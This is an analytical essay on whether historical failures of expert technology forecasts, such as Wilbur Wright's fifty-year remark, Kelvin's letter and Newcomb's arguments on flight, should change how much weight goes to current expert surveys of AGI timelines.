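# When past technology forecasting failures are informative about expert opinion on AGI timelines

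## The argument from past failures and what it could prove

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A system that could do the whole job of an accountant, a chemist and a translator would qualify, but a chess program does not, however well it plays. People who have to plan for AGI mostly rely on experts to estimate when it will arrive, and these are usually AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), a report on a large survey, gives the usual reason for asking them, which is that they know the technology and its history. It also cautions that their expertise is in AI research rather than in forecasting.

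Experts have often been wrong about when a technology would arrive, and writers on AI use that history to argue about how much to trust today's experts. Some cite the scientists who dismissed aeroplanes and atomic energy shortly before both arrived, and conclude that nobody should feel safe because an expert says AGI is distant. Others cite decades of unfulfilled promises from AI researchers as a reason not to believe experts who say AGI is near.

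### The case against "far off"

The best-known version of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) responded to people who thought AGI was so distant that safety work could wait for a clear sign of its approach. He replied that no such sign will come. He wrote that it is "very often the case" that an important technology still looks decades away five years before it arrives, even to the scientists closest to it. His examples include Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and the physicists Ernest Rutherford and Enrico Fermi, who dismissed nuclear energy in the decade before the first reactor.

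Besides giving examples, Yudkowsky explains why experts would go wrong. He thinks a forecast of "fifty years" usually means that the forecaster doesn't see how to do the thing, which feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. The date depends on the few people who know most, so a scientist of average knowledge who judges by how hard the problem feels will be late to notice that a breakthrough is close. Tools also improve. When Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how old a feat of neural-network research had to be before one graduate student could repeat it in a week, the most common answer was five years.

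Yudkowsky also doubts that most confident forecasts come from any model of progress. At one conference, after a panel of well-known AI researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them for the least impressive feat that they were confident AI could not perform within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score at the time was between 50 and 60%. Within months a new result reached about 70%, though Yudkowsky acknowledges that this did not disprove the prediction. He was struck that people so sure about the coming decades had almost nothing ready to say about the next two years.

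The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord makes a shorter version of the argument, using the same cases, in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. In a passage reproduced in Goodreads' *The Precipice Quotes*, he accepts that confident dismissals by eminent scientists are a reason to be sceptical of a technology, but not to "bet our lives against it", because "their track record just isn't good enough for that."

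### The case against "soon"

MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* quotes Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who wrote in October 2024 that "in AI, it almost always takes longer." He was explaining why human-level AI might arrive well after the several years to a decade he expected it to take. There is plenty of evidence for his claim in the history of AI. The researchers who founded the field in 1956 wanted to build machines that rivalled human intelligence, and by the 1980s many of their successors had given up that aim for narrower ones. Periods of excitement about AI have ended in "AI winters", when funding and interest declined.

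*AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, an online essay, uses newer failures for the same purpose. It cites a 2016 remark by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, which it treats as a forecast that AI would take over all radiology jobs by 2021. It also cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That didn't happen in time, but AI has since come to write most of the code at the leading laboratories, so a forecast can miss its date and still be roughly right about what will happen.

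Together, the two lists of failures do not show that forecasts err in one particular direction. MIRI sets Wright's fifty-year estimate beside fusion power, which has been "twenty years away" for the past fifty years. It concludes that scientists and engineers have been much better at judging whether a technology is feasible than at predicting when it will arrive. The technology analyst Benedict Evans is blunter about arguments of this general type. In *Not even wrong*, he says that neither "It doesn't work today" as an objection to a new technology nor "everything didn't work once" as a defence has any value. He would rather ask whether anyone knows what to do next.

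Michael Aird, a researcher on existential risk, replied to Ord and Yudkowsky in *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020). Aird largely agrees with their conclusions but questions whether the famous cases are as clear as they look, and whether Ord and Yudkowsky chose them in a way that lets anyone generalise from them. Aird also quotes the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, who found that most arguments for and against long-range forecasting are anecdotal, listing either a few old predictions that came true or a few that failed.

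### What a forecast states

Judging whether an expert was wrong requires knowing what the expert forecast. A *timeline forecast* states how likely AGI is to exist by given dates. For example, Ord's chapter on AI, reprinted in the online post *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, describes a 2016 survey in which more than 300 machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average they gave a 10% chance by 2025 and 50% by 2061.

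A forecast's *median year* is the year at which its probability reaches 50%, here 2061. Its *horizon* is the time between making the forecast and the date it is about, here nine years for the 2025 figure and forty-five for the 2061 figure. Ord warns that such a survey measures what experts find plausible, not when AGI will come.

Even two dates give only part of a timeline forecast, because a full forecast is a probability distribution over all the years in which the event might happen. The spread of that distribution can matter more than its middle. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) gives Ord's current median as 2038, but the range to which Ord assigns 80% runs from about three years away to more than a hundred. Reporting this as "Ord says 2038" leaves out most of the forecast. The forecast is also specifically about AI that could take over the world and would at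 least double the pace of science, so a forecaster with a looser definition could name an earlier year without disagreeing with Ord. Ord counts dropping the range and using one word for different things among the common mistakes in discussions of AGI.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, and it rains on about ten of them, the forecaster is well calibrated. A single wet day tells us very little about the forecaster's calibration. Similarly, 2025 ended without machines that could do every human task better and more cheaply, but this is very weak evidence for or against researchers who had given such machines a 10% chance of existing by then.

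A *reference class* is the set of past cases someone uses to estimate how likely something is in a new case, and a *base rate* is how often it happened in that set. A bank that wonders whether a new restaurant will last five years might use all the restaurants that opened in the same city as its reference class. If 40% of them lasted five years, the base rate is 40%. The bank might get a different figure if it looked only at restaurants with an experienced owner. Much of the disagreement over past failures is about which reference class to use. One side groups AGI with technologies that scientists wrongly called distant, and the other groups it with AI projects that researchers wrongly called near. Both classes are defined by failed forecasts, so the base rate of failure in each is high by construction.

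### Three conclusions that look alike

Writers who cite past failures may be after any of three conclusions:

- (a) Experts can be badly wrong, so "far off" is no guarantee.
- (b) Experts are usually wrong.
- (c) Experts err in a known direction, for example by expecting technologies too late.

One sound case is enough for (a), where "sound" means only that a real expert made the forecast, meant it, and expressed high confidence in it. Aird accepts that clear cases of this sort would be very strong evidence that an expert's calling something "impossible" or "far away" doesn't guarantee that it is. This modest conclusion should surprise only people who thought the experts were almost certainly right, though Aird suspects that many people do start with that view. It can still matter a great deal in practice. Ord observes that if an asteroid had a greater than 10% chance of causing human extinction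 this century, there would be little debate about whether to work on deflecting it. Similarly, a person can think AGI is probably distant and still want preparations to begin. The same conclusion applies to experts who call AGI imminent, since it doesn't depend on the direction of the failed forecast's error.

Showing that experts are *usually* wrong requires comparing their failed forecasts with all the forecasts they made, including the correct ones that nobody quotes. A list of famous failures covers only the failures. Looking back only at technologies that arrived can also make accurate forecasts seem wrong. Suppose that each of a hundred technologies has a 2% chance of arriving in any given year, and that the experts know this. The average wait is then fifty years, and because the yearly chance never changes, "about fifty years away" remains an accurate answer every year until the technology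 arrives. About ten of the hundred technologies will arrive within the first five years. A historian who studies only those ten will find that each one seemed fifty years away until it arrived, even though the experts made no mistake.

So even if Yudkowsky is right that technologies tend to look decades away five years before they arrive, it doesn't follow that experts are usually wrong when they call something decades away. He starts from technologies that arrived and looks back at the forecasts. Someone who has just heard an expert call AGI distant needs to know what share of all the things experts called distant came soon. The example does support the modest conclusion, since an expert who took "fifty years" to mean "certainly not within ten" would be wrong about roughly eighteen of the hundred technologies.

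A claim that experts err in a particular direction also requires signed errors from a fair sample of forecasts. A signed error records both the size of a miss and whether the forecast was too early or too late. A forecast of 2040 is ten years too late if the technology arrives in 2030 and ten years too early if it arrives in 2050. Both errors are large, but they average to zero. For technologies that have not yet arrived, the final error is unknown. Leaving them out excludes many of the most over-optimistic forecasts, including those for fusion, and so makes experts look more pessimistic than they are.

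There are plausible reasons to expect forecasts to be biased towards dates that are too late. Gwern, in *Technology Forecasting*, suggests that pessimists assume a technology must come by one particular route, see an obstacle on it, and stop looking, although any one of many routes would be enough. But this does not show whether the bias outweighs whatever makes other forecasters optimistic. Even within AI, whether forecasts have been too late or too early depends on whose are counted. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* judges that AI researchers' survey answers have been too pessimistic. In 2022 they expected AI to manage simple Python code only around 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. *2025 in AI predictions*, which scores published predictions yearly, found that those about 2025 mostly overestimated progress, though it describes the predictions gathered each year as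 a convenience sample and does not claim that they are representative.

The three conclusions also call for different responses. Only a known direction of error is a reason to move the median year earlier or later. A high rate of error with no known direction is a reason to spread the probability more widely on both sides of the median.

### What Ord and Yudkowsky assert

Ord asserts only (a). He treats a confident dismissal as real evidence against a technology, which would be odd if he thought such dismissals were usually wrong. He immediately adds that there is "no shortage of examples" of scientists who said a technology was just around the corner when it was decades away or never came at all.

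Yudkowsky goes further. His "very often" is a claim about frequency, which brings him close to (b), at least for the timing of major breakthroughs. He thinks confident predictions of timing are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead. He does not say that a forecast of "fifty years" is a sign that something is about to happen, and he notes that people also called flight decades away when it was decades away. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky 2021) describes errors in both directions, with some people putting flight and nuclear weapons fifty years off when they were two years away, and others announcing them decades too early. But two of his explanations, that most experts lack the best ideas in their field and that they judge by the tools of the day, would produce dates that are too late. A reader could easily conclude (c) from the 2017 essay, although the essay does not state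 it.

*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells the Fermi story to make a point close to (a), that even a renowned expert's first intuitions are often a poor guide to drastic change. Another page of the supplement, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, says that nobody knows the date, but one of its headings is "Experts keep being surprised by how fast AI progress happens." This heading implies that experts tend to expect progress too late, and the page supports it with recent forecasts about AI rather than with aeroplanes or reactors. LeCun's "almost always takes longer" implies that they tend to expect it too early. Both claims cannot be true of the same set of forecasts, and a few striking cases on either side will not show which is right.

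### The order of the checks

A reader can test an argument from past failures step by step, starting with whether anyone made the old forecast it cites. If nobody did, the example needs no further analysis.

1. Establish what today's experts forecast: which kind of AI, with what probability, by what date.
2. Find out whether the expert in the old story made the forecast at all, and who recorded it, and when.
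3. Find out how confident the expert was. "Unlikely" and "impossible" fail in different ways.
4. Ask how the writer came by the examples, and whether successful forecasts had any chance of appearing among them.
5. Look for studies that scored many old forecasts, good and bad alike, and take the error rate and the direction of error from those.
6. Compare the old case with AGI, and ask whether whatever misled the earlier expert is also at work now.
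7. Look at how forecasters of AI itself have done, both in the field's early decades and recently.
8. Decide how far the current forecast should move, and in which direction.

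## What AI experts now forecast about AGI

We need to know what today's experts forecast before we can judge whether past failures should lower our trust in them. The best recent evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the panel's eighth survey wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

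### The panel's forecast

The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, judged by 2025 standards. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A system that outperformed nearly all lawyers and programmers but not nearly all architects would not qualify.

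The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI in this sense will exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year for its arrival was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, usually on questions that resolve within a year. They also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

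The 2050 figure assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't. Multiplying each probability by 0.8 to account for this gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

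The question's wording adds some uncertainty. Panellists were forecasting when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so anyone who expects a long dispute over the definition should name a later year. A footnote in the same post describes AGI as exceeding "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is a higher standard over a more loosely defined range of work. The next wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic backsliding.

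The panel's expectations are rising, though not quickly. The institute asked in mid-2025 and again in this wave how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. Among experts who answered both times, the share who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. The experts' average on the institute's ten-level scale rose by only 0.2.

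### The disputed scenario question

An earlier LEAP question shows how easily a survey result can be mistaken for a forecast that the respondents didn't make. Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's first report, described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030. The institute had asked panellists what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match, but it reported their answers as probabilities, with experts giving a 23% chance to rapid progress and 28% to slow progress.

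Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that the share of the panel expected to choose a scenario is a different quantity from the scenario's probability. A panellist who answers 23% for rapid progress may be sure that the outcome will be ambiguous, and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid while everyone else calls it moderate. Or she may see a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that the whole panel will call it rapid. Her answer is the same in both cases, but in the first she sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid".

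The blogger titotal described the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* and raised it with the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute changed the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*, the post that had announced the results. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The Wave 8 question on AGI avoids this problem because experts give a probability directly, although the event still depends on the panel's verdict.

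Bouchard's other objection, which is harder to settle, was that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI, so sceptics had no option that matched their view. Defenders of the survey replied that AI could already do most of what the scenario described. If Bouchard is right, the answers are weak evidence of how many experts expect progress to stall.

### The AI Impacts surveys

LEAP began only in 2025. The surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that has asked AI researchers nearly identical questions since 2016, provide a longer record. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds. AI Impacts invited people who had recently published at leading AI venues. It drew from two venues in 2022 and six in 2023, and the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but the results were still unpublished in October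 2025.

The main question, which Ord cites from the 2016 round, is about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts calls this "high-level machine intelligence", and unlike LEAP's AGI it includes physical work. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2061 in the 2016 round, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. That date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier in the 2023 survey, after ChatGPT had launched.

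AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. In the 2023 forecast, the chance of this reached 50% in 2116, 69 years later than for every task. This is very odd, because an occupation is made up of tasks. Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

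The researchers who ran the survey do not know why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differ. They point out that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may bring obstacles to mind. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have imagined that a few jobs, such as the priesthood, would stay human, or may not have thought carefully. The first of these explanations is hard to reconcile with the instructions, which told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes merely from being human.

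A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents how likely a milestone was by certain fixed years, and asked the other half when it would reach certain fixed probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, forecasts reached a 50% chance after 34 years in the first group and after 17 years in the second.

Respondents who had worked out a forecast in advance would have given much the same answer however the question was asked. Many evidently had not, and came up with one during the survey. So a date like 2047 is weak evidence of what AI researchers firmly believe, and anyone who argues that it is, say, ten years too late is disputing a figure that a different question could have moved by more than that. Changes between surveys are more trustworthy, because the wording stayed almost the same. Even the 34-year answer in 2023 was shorter than the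 combined answer of 37 years in 2022.

The published curves also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts fit a smooth distribution to each respondent's answers and then average the distributions. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both steps involve judgement.

Other critics doubt that the respondents represent the field, since only 15% of those invited took part. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responds in *FAQ* (2025) by citing an analysis in which surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect a response rate of around 10%, and a recent survey of AI researchers that got 4%. Her team wrote individually to about 20,000 authors, paid those who took part, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" to avoid mainly attracting people worried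 about AI. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey.

Much of Grace's defence concerns the survey's questions about human extinction, which have drawn the most criticism, but one of her checks is relevant to the forecast dates. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence earlier, so correcting for this would make the forecast earlier. Grace sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable", and values them partly because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about it.

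### People who forecast AGI for a living

Most of the researchers in these surveys spend little of their working time forecasting, but the AI Futures Project, a small group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, specialises in it. Its best-known members are Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland, a leader of the successful forecasting team Samotsvety.

Kokotajlo and Lifland define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Their latest forecasts appeared in August 2026. Kokotajlo's median was November 2028, with a 23% chance by the end of 2027, according to figures a reader quoted on the AI Futures Project's site. Lifland's median is several years later. It was January 2035 at the start of 2026, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that both men's medians had moved about a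 year and a half earlier.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) combine trend extrapolation with a good deal of judgement in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They first estimate when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Their simplest version starts with "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo puts it at 2 today and thinks full automation corresponds to about 20. He assumes that the extra speed due to AI (the uplift minus one) doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 would then take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives an estimate of spring 2028.

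The result is sensitive to the starting uplift. A study by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would increase the wait from 21 months to about 33. Two other methods, one based on the length of the tasks AI can complete and one on AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this somewhat encouraging, though he had chosen the inputs to all three methods himself.

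These forecasters also change their minds. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shows that Kokotajlo's median moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, then to December 2030 by January 2026. Seven months later it was 2028 again. Other specialists have changed their views similarly. According to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents would take another decade to work properly. Two months later he described them as a powerful alien tool that was shaking his profession.

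People who forecast AGI full time also disagree. In the comments on Lifland and colleagues' August update, a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were not converging as Kokotajlo's forecast date approached, and Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

Part of the two-decade gap between Kokotajlo's forecast and the LEAP experts' reflects different questions rather than disagreement. Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The LEAP question has no such condition, so a panellist who expects regulation or a war over Taiwan's chip factories can give a later date without thinking the technology is harder to build. The difference in definitions narrows the gap, because the AI Futures Project requires AI to match the top experts, which is a higher standard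 than LEAP's of beating the 90th percentile.

### Who counts as an expert

Leaders of AI companies expect AGI sooner than most of the people surveyed. 80,000 Hours reports that in January 2025 they were saying it would take two to five years. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has spoken of 2026 or 2027, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who used to say five to ten years, now says perhaps five. They see the next generation of systems before anyone else, but they also chose to build their careers on AI and have investors to persuade. 80,000 Hours thinks they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though still too optimistic.

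| Who makes the forecast | What they forecast | When it reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| Authors at six leading AI venues, 2023 | Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
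| The same survey, 2023 | Machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, February 2026 | A four-part test that includes robotics | 2033 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, August 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with no deliberate slowdown | November 2028 |
| Leaders of AI companies, January 2025 | AGI, usually without a clear definition | No stated median; "two to five years" |

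The "AI experts" in these sources are very different groups of people. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the 277 experts who answered one of LEAP's early surveys were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Fewer than half came from computer science or industry. That mix is reasonable for a question about occupations and costs, but LEAP is a poor match for stories about Wright or Fermi, who were working on the technology themselves. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers, but someone can publish a paper on one kind of algorithm without having a view on where the whole field is heading.

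Yudkowsky argued that even the scientists closest to a breakthrough may think it is far away. In AI today, many of the people closest to the most advanced systems say that AGI is near, and much of the scepticism comes from people further from them. Anyone who uses Wright's story against today's sceptics has to explain why the sceptics, rather than the company leaders, are in Wright's position.

### Dismissal or wide distribution

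The LEAP experts have not ruled out AGI, unlike the experts in the old stories, who ruled something out or are remembered as having done so. Their answers imply about a one in five chance of AGI by 2039, and about the same chance that it won't arrive this century. Past cases of eminent scientists wrongly calling things impossible therefore give them no reason to change their forecast. A critic who thinks the chance by 2039 should be two in five needs evidence about how often such forecasts fail, and in which direction. A model had almost reached the panel's end-of-2026 forecast on one coding measure before the survey closed, but that is a single short-term result.

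A wide range for the LEAP panel doesn't by itself show that the typical panellist is unsure, because confident people who disagree can also produce a wide range. If half of a group were certain that AGI would come in 2030 and the other half were certain of 2100, averaging their forecasts would produce a very wide spread, even though every member was overconfident.

Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance that AGI will come after November 2028 even if nothing slows it down, so he isn't confidently predicting that it will come soon either. The failed promises of earlier AI researchers are a stronger reason to doubt a company leader who names a date without a range.

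Among current forecasts, the closest to past experts' dismissals of new technology is in the AI Impacts survey. According to 80,000 Hours, the median respondent in 2023 gave only a 5% chance that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and 10% by 2043. This is hard to reconcile with the same survey's 50% chance of machines doing *every* task by 2047, even allowing for the 2047 figure coming from averaged distributions rather than a median answer. A 5% chance over ten years is a confident forecast, so past cases of experts being confident and wrong are directly relevant to it.

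## Checking the historical record: powered flight

An old forecast is evidence about experts only if an expert really made it. Many of the best-known examples concern heavier-than-air flight. Ord says the list of eminent scientists who thought such flight impossible or decades away has become a cliché, but he doesn't name them. Yudkowsky links to a list that gives no sources. For *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Aird looked up the first and last quotations on that list. The first seemed genuine, but for the last he found mostly inspirational pages that repeated it without a source.

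Five questions help to decide whether a quotation of this kind is a failed expert forecast:

1. Is there a source from the time, or only a later recollection?
2. Was it a sincere forecast, or was the speaker joking or letting off steam?
3. What exactly did the speaker call impossible or distant?
4. Did the speaker have relevant expertise?
5. What happened, and when?

The third question matters because people who doubted flying machines often doubted different things. *visions of air-ships hovering over a doomed city* (2011) reports that George Sutherland, who wrote a book about the inventions he expected in the twentieth century, thought a flying machine might work as a toy but could never matter much to the economy. He was badly wrong about the usefulness of flight, but that is a different mistake from thinking nobody would fly.

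### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

The outcome is undisputed. In a September 1908 article for The Century, the Wright brothers described their four flights on 17 December 1903, the longest of which lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet. If Wilbur Wright really forecast in 1901 that flight was fifty years away, he was off by about 48 years.

Ord's evidence for the forecast is a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, in which Wilbur recalled what he had told his brother Orville. Wilbur was speaking seven years after the fact, and the story makes his achievement more impressive.

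Aird suggests three reasons why the story, even if it reports Wilbur's 1908 words accurately, may not describe a failed forecast. Wilbur may have invented it, his memory may have changed over the years, or he may have made the remark in 1901 out of frustration, without meaning it as an estimate. Aird adds that even a sincere remark, made once and in private during years of work, is weak evidence about the forecasts experts make in public.

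Some readers thought Aird was too generous to Wilbur. One commenter replied that Aird had no evidence against the usual interpretation of the story and was only speculating. Another doubted that these examples were worse than the average expert prediction of the twentieth century, and complained that there are too many ways to excuse a failed forecast as not "serious". Aird thought this second objection had some force, but said he had only claimed that the cases were less clear than they looked. Asking the same five questions about every quotation partly addresses this objection, because it leaves less room to invent a new excuse for each one.

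Other accounts of the remark help in choosing between Aird's readings. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes Wilbur's recollection that the brothers left Kitty Hawk, their test site in North Carolina, in 1901 thinking their experiments had failed. Their new glider had much less lift than they had calculated. In this version, Wilbur predicted that men would fly some day, but that it would "not be within our lifetime." Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years, as Time also prints it.

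The changing number suggests that memory altered the details. But the brothers agreed on the main point, that Wilbur was discouraged in 1901 and said flight was a long way off, so Wilbur probably didn't invent the whole story for a French audience. Orville's memory is not fully independent evidence, though, because he had years to hear his brother tell the story.

Aird's third reading has the best support. On 18 September 1901, less than a month after leaving Kitty Hawk, Wilbur gave a speech to engineers in Chicago, published as *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901). He divided the problem of flight into wings, engines, and balance and steering. He said the first two were already solved to a certain extent, and that when someone worked out the third, "the age of flying machines will have arrived." He had held a similar view before the bad summer, telling his father in a September 1900 letter,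 reproduced by Smithsonian Education, that the motor problem would be solved quickly once a machine was under proper control.

The speech doesn't prove that Wilbur expected to fly soon, because he gave no date, and someone can think only one problem remains and still expect it to take decades to solve. He also had good reasons to be gloomy, since the published tables of air pressure were unreliable and the glider sometimes turned the opposite way from what he intended. But in his considered public account of the problem, he doesn't sound as if he thought flight was fifty years away.

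The Paris speech also shouldn't be taken too literally. According to Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright (7 quotes)*, Wilbur told his audience that he had distrusted himself and avoided predictions ever since 1901. Yet in January of the year he gave the speech, he wrote a letter, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, in which he stood by his prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently.

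### Lord Kelvin's letter

Lists of failed predictions often say that the physicist Lord Kelvin declared heavier-than-air flying machines impossible, usually in 1895. In *The Wright Flyer*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, Mr. Miskatonic tried to trace several of Kelvin's supposed remarks and found that the websites quoting them mostly cited one another. Only one quotation had a source, a letter in which Kelvin said he had no faith in flight. Mr. Miskatonic thought this quotation was much less laughable in context than the "impossible" line.

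Kelvin wrote the letter in 1896 to B. F. S. Baden-Powell, an army officer who experimented with kites that could lift a man. According to Archives Hub, Baden-Powell had agreed that November to become honorary secretary of the Aeronautical Society of Great Britain. The society was down to three members when he set out to rebuild it, according to the University of Houston. Kelvin declined to join. As QuoteWise quotes the letter, he had been greatly interested in the kites but had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation other than ballooning, and he didn't expect good results from any of the trials he had heard about.

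Kelvin's letter is good evidence of what he thought, because he wrote it at the time and had no need to be so emphatic if he only wanted a polite excuse. But he gave no date or argument, and he expressed a lack of faith without claiming that powered flight was impossible. His knowledge of physics was relevant, although he was not working on flying machines.

Kelvin's two statements also differed in accuracy. He was roughly right about the projects he knew of, since most of the trials of the 1890s ended badly. The Wrights' article in The Century describes how the inventor Hiram Maxim spent $100,000 and then gave up, how Clément Ader's machine failed despite French government money, and how the glider pilots Otto Lilienthal and Percy Pilcher died in accidents. But Kelvin was wrong to have no faith in winged flight, which came seven years later.

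### Simon Newcomb's argument

Simon Newcomb, a prominent American astronomer and mathematician, explained his doubts at length, which makes them easier to assess. In *Is the Airship Coming?*, published in McClure's Magazine in September 1901, he declined to answer yes or no, because a "no" would lead people to remind him of philosophers who had wrongly called things impossible.

The argument from past failures was already familiar in 1901, and Newcomb disputed its reference class. He said that past wonders are no reason to expect one that people have long sought and never found. Mathematicians tried to square the circle for thousands of years before proving it impossible, and Newcomb thought flight might be the same kind of problem.

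Newcomb's main technical argument was about size. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its volume, and so its weight, eightfold, but increases its wing area only fourfold, so each square foot of wing has to support twice as much weight. He inferred that the smallest machines would fly first, and expected the first successful flyer to be a watchmaker's work that could carry nothing heavier than an insect. He concluded that a machine able to carry even one man from place to place at will would require "some new metal or some new force."

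The arithmetic was correct. As boys, the Wrights had noticed that their toy helicopters flew worse the larger they built them. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a designer can change the machine's shape or make it fly faster. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the doubled machine needs to fly only about 1.4 times as fast to support its extra weight. There was also evidence against the forecast about insects. In 1896, unmanned steam-powered models built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown more than half a mile.

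Newcomb returned to the subject in *The Independent* on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew. In a passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024), he imagined an aeroplane moving at several hundred feet per second. He thought it would fall as soon as it slowed down, so he asked how the pilot could stop, and he doubted that any inventor had even put a workable solution on paper.

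Wilbur had told the Chicago engineers two years earlier that he and Orville had landed their glider on sand at more than 20 miles an hour without damage to machine or pilot. The powered machine also needed far less speed than Newcomb assumed. It covered 852 feet in 59 seconds against a wind of about 20 miles an hour, so its airspeed was around 30 miles an hour, or 44 feet per second. Newcomb understood mechanics, but he seems not to have known what people in the field had already done. Yudkowsky's explanation, that a scientist without the best knowledge in a field will be late to see a breakthrough coming, fits Newcomb better than Wilbur Wright.

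People often quote Newcomb's forecast without the conditions he attached to it. In the *Independent* article, as excerpted by Today in Science History, he thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would see natural forces that let people fly between continents faster than a bird. His doubts were about what inventors could do with known materials and forces.

Newcomb's most famous sentence appears in his *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). He wrote that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces could make a practicable machine in which men would "fly long distances through the air", and that this seemed to him as fully demonstrated as any physical fact could be. According to the preface, Newcomb took the essay mainly from *The Independent* and partly from *McClure's*, so dating every sentence to 1903 is risky. He changed at least one passage, describing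 the forces that would carry people between continents as "quite likely" in the article but only "not impossible" in the book.

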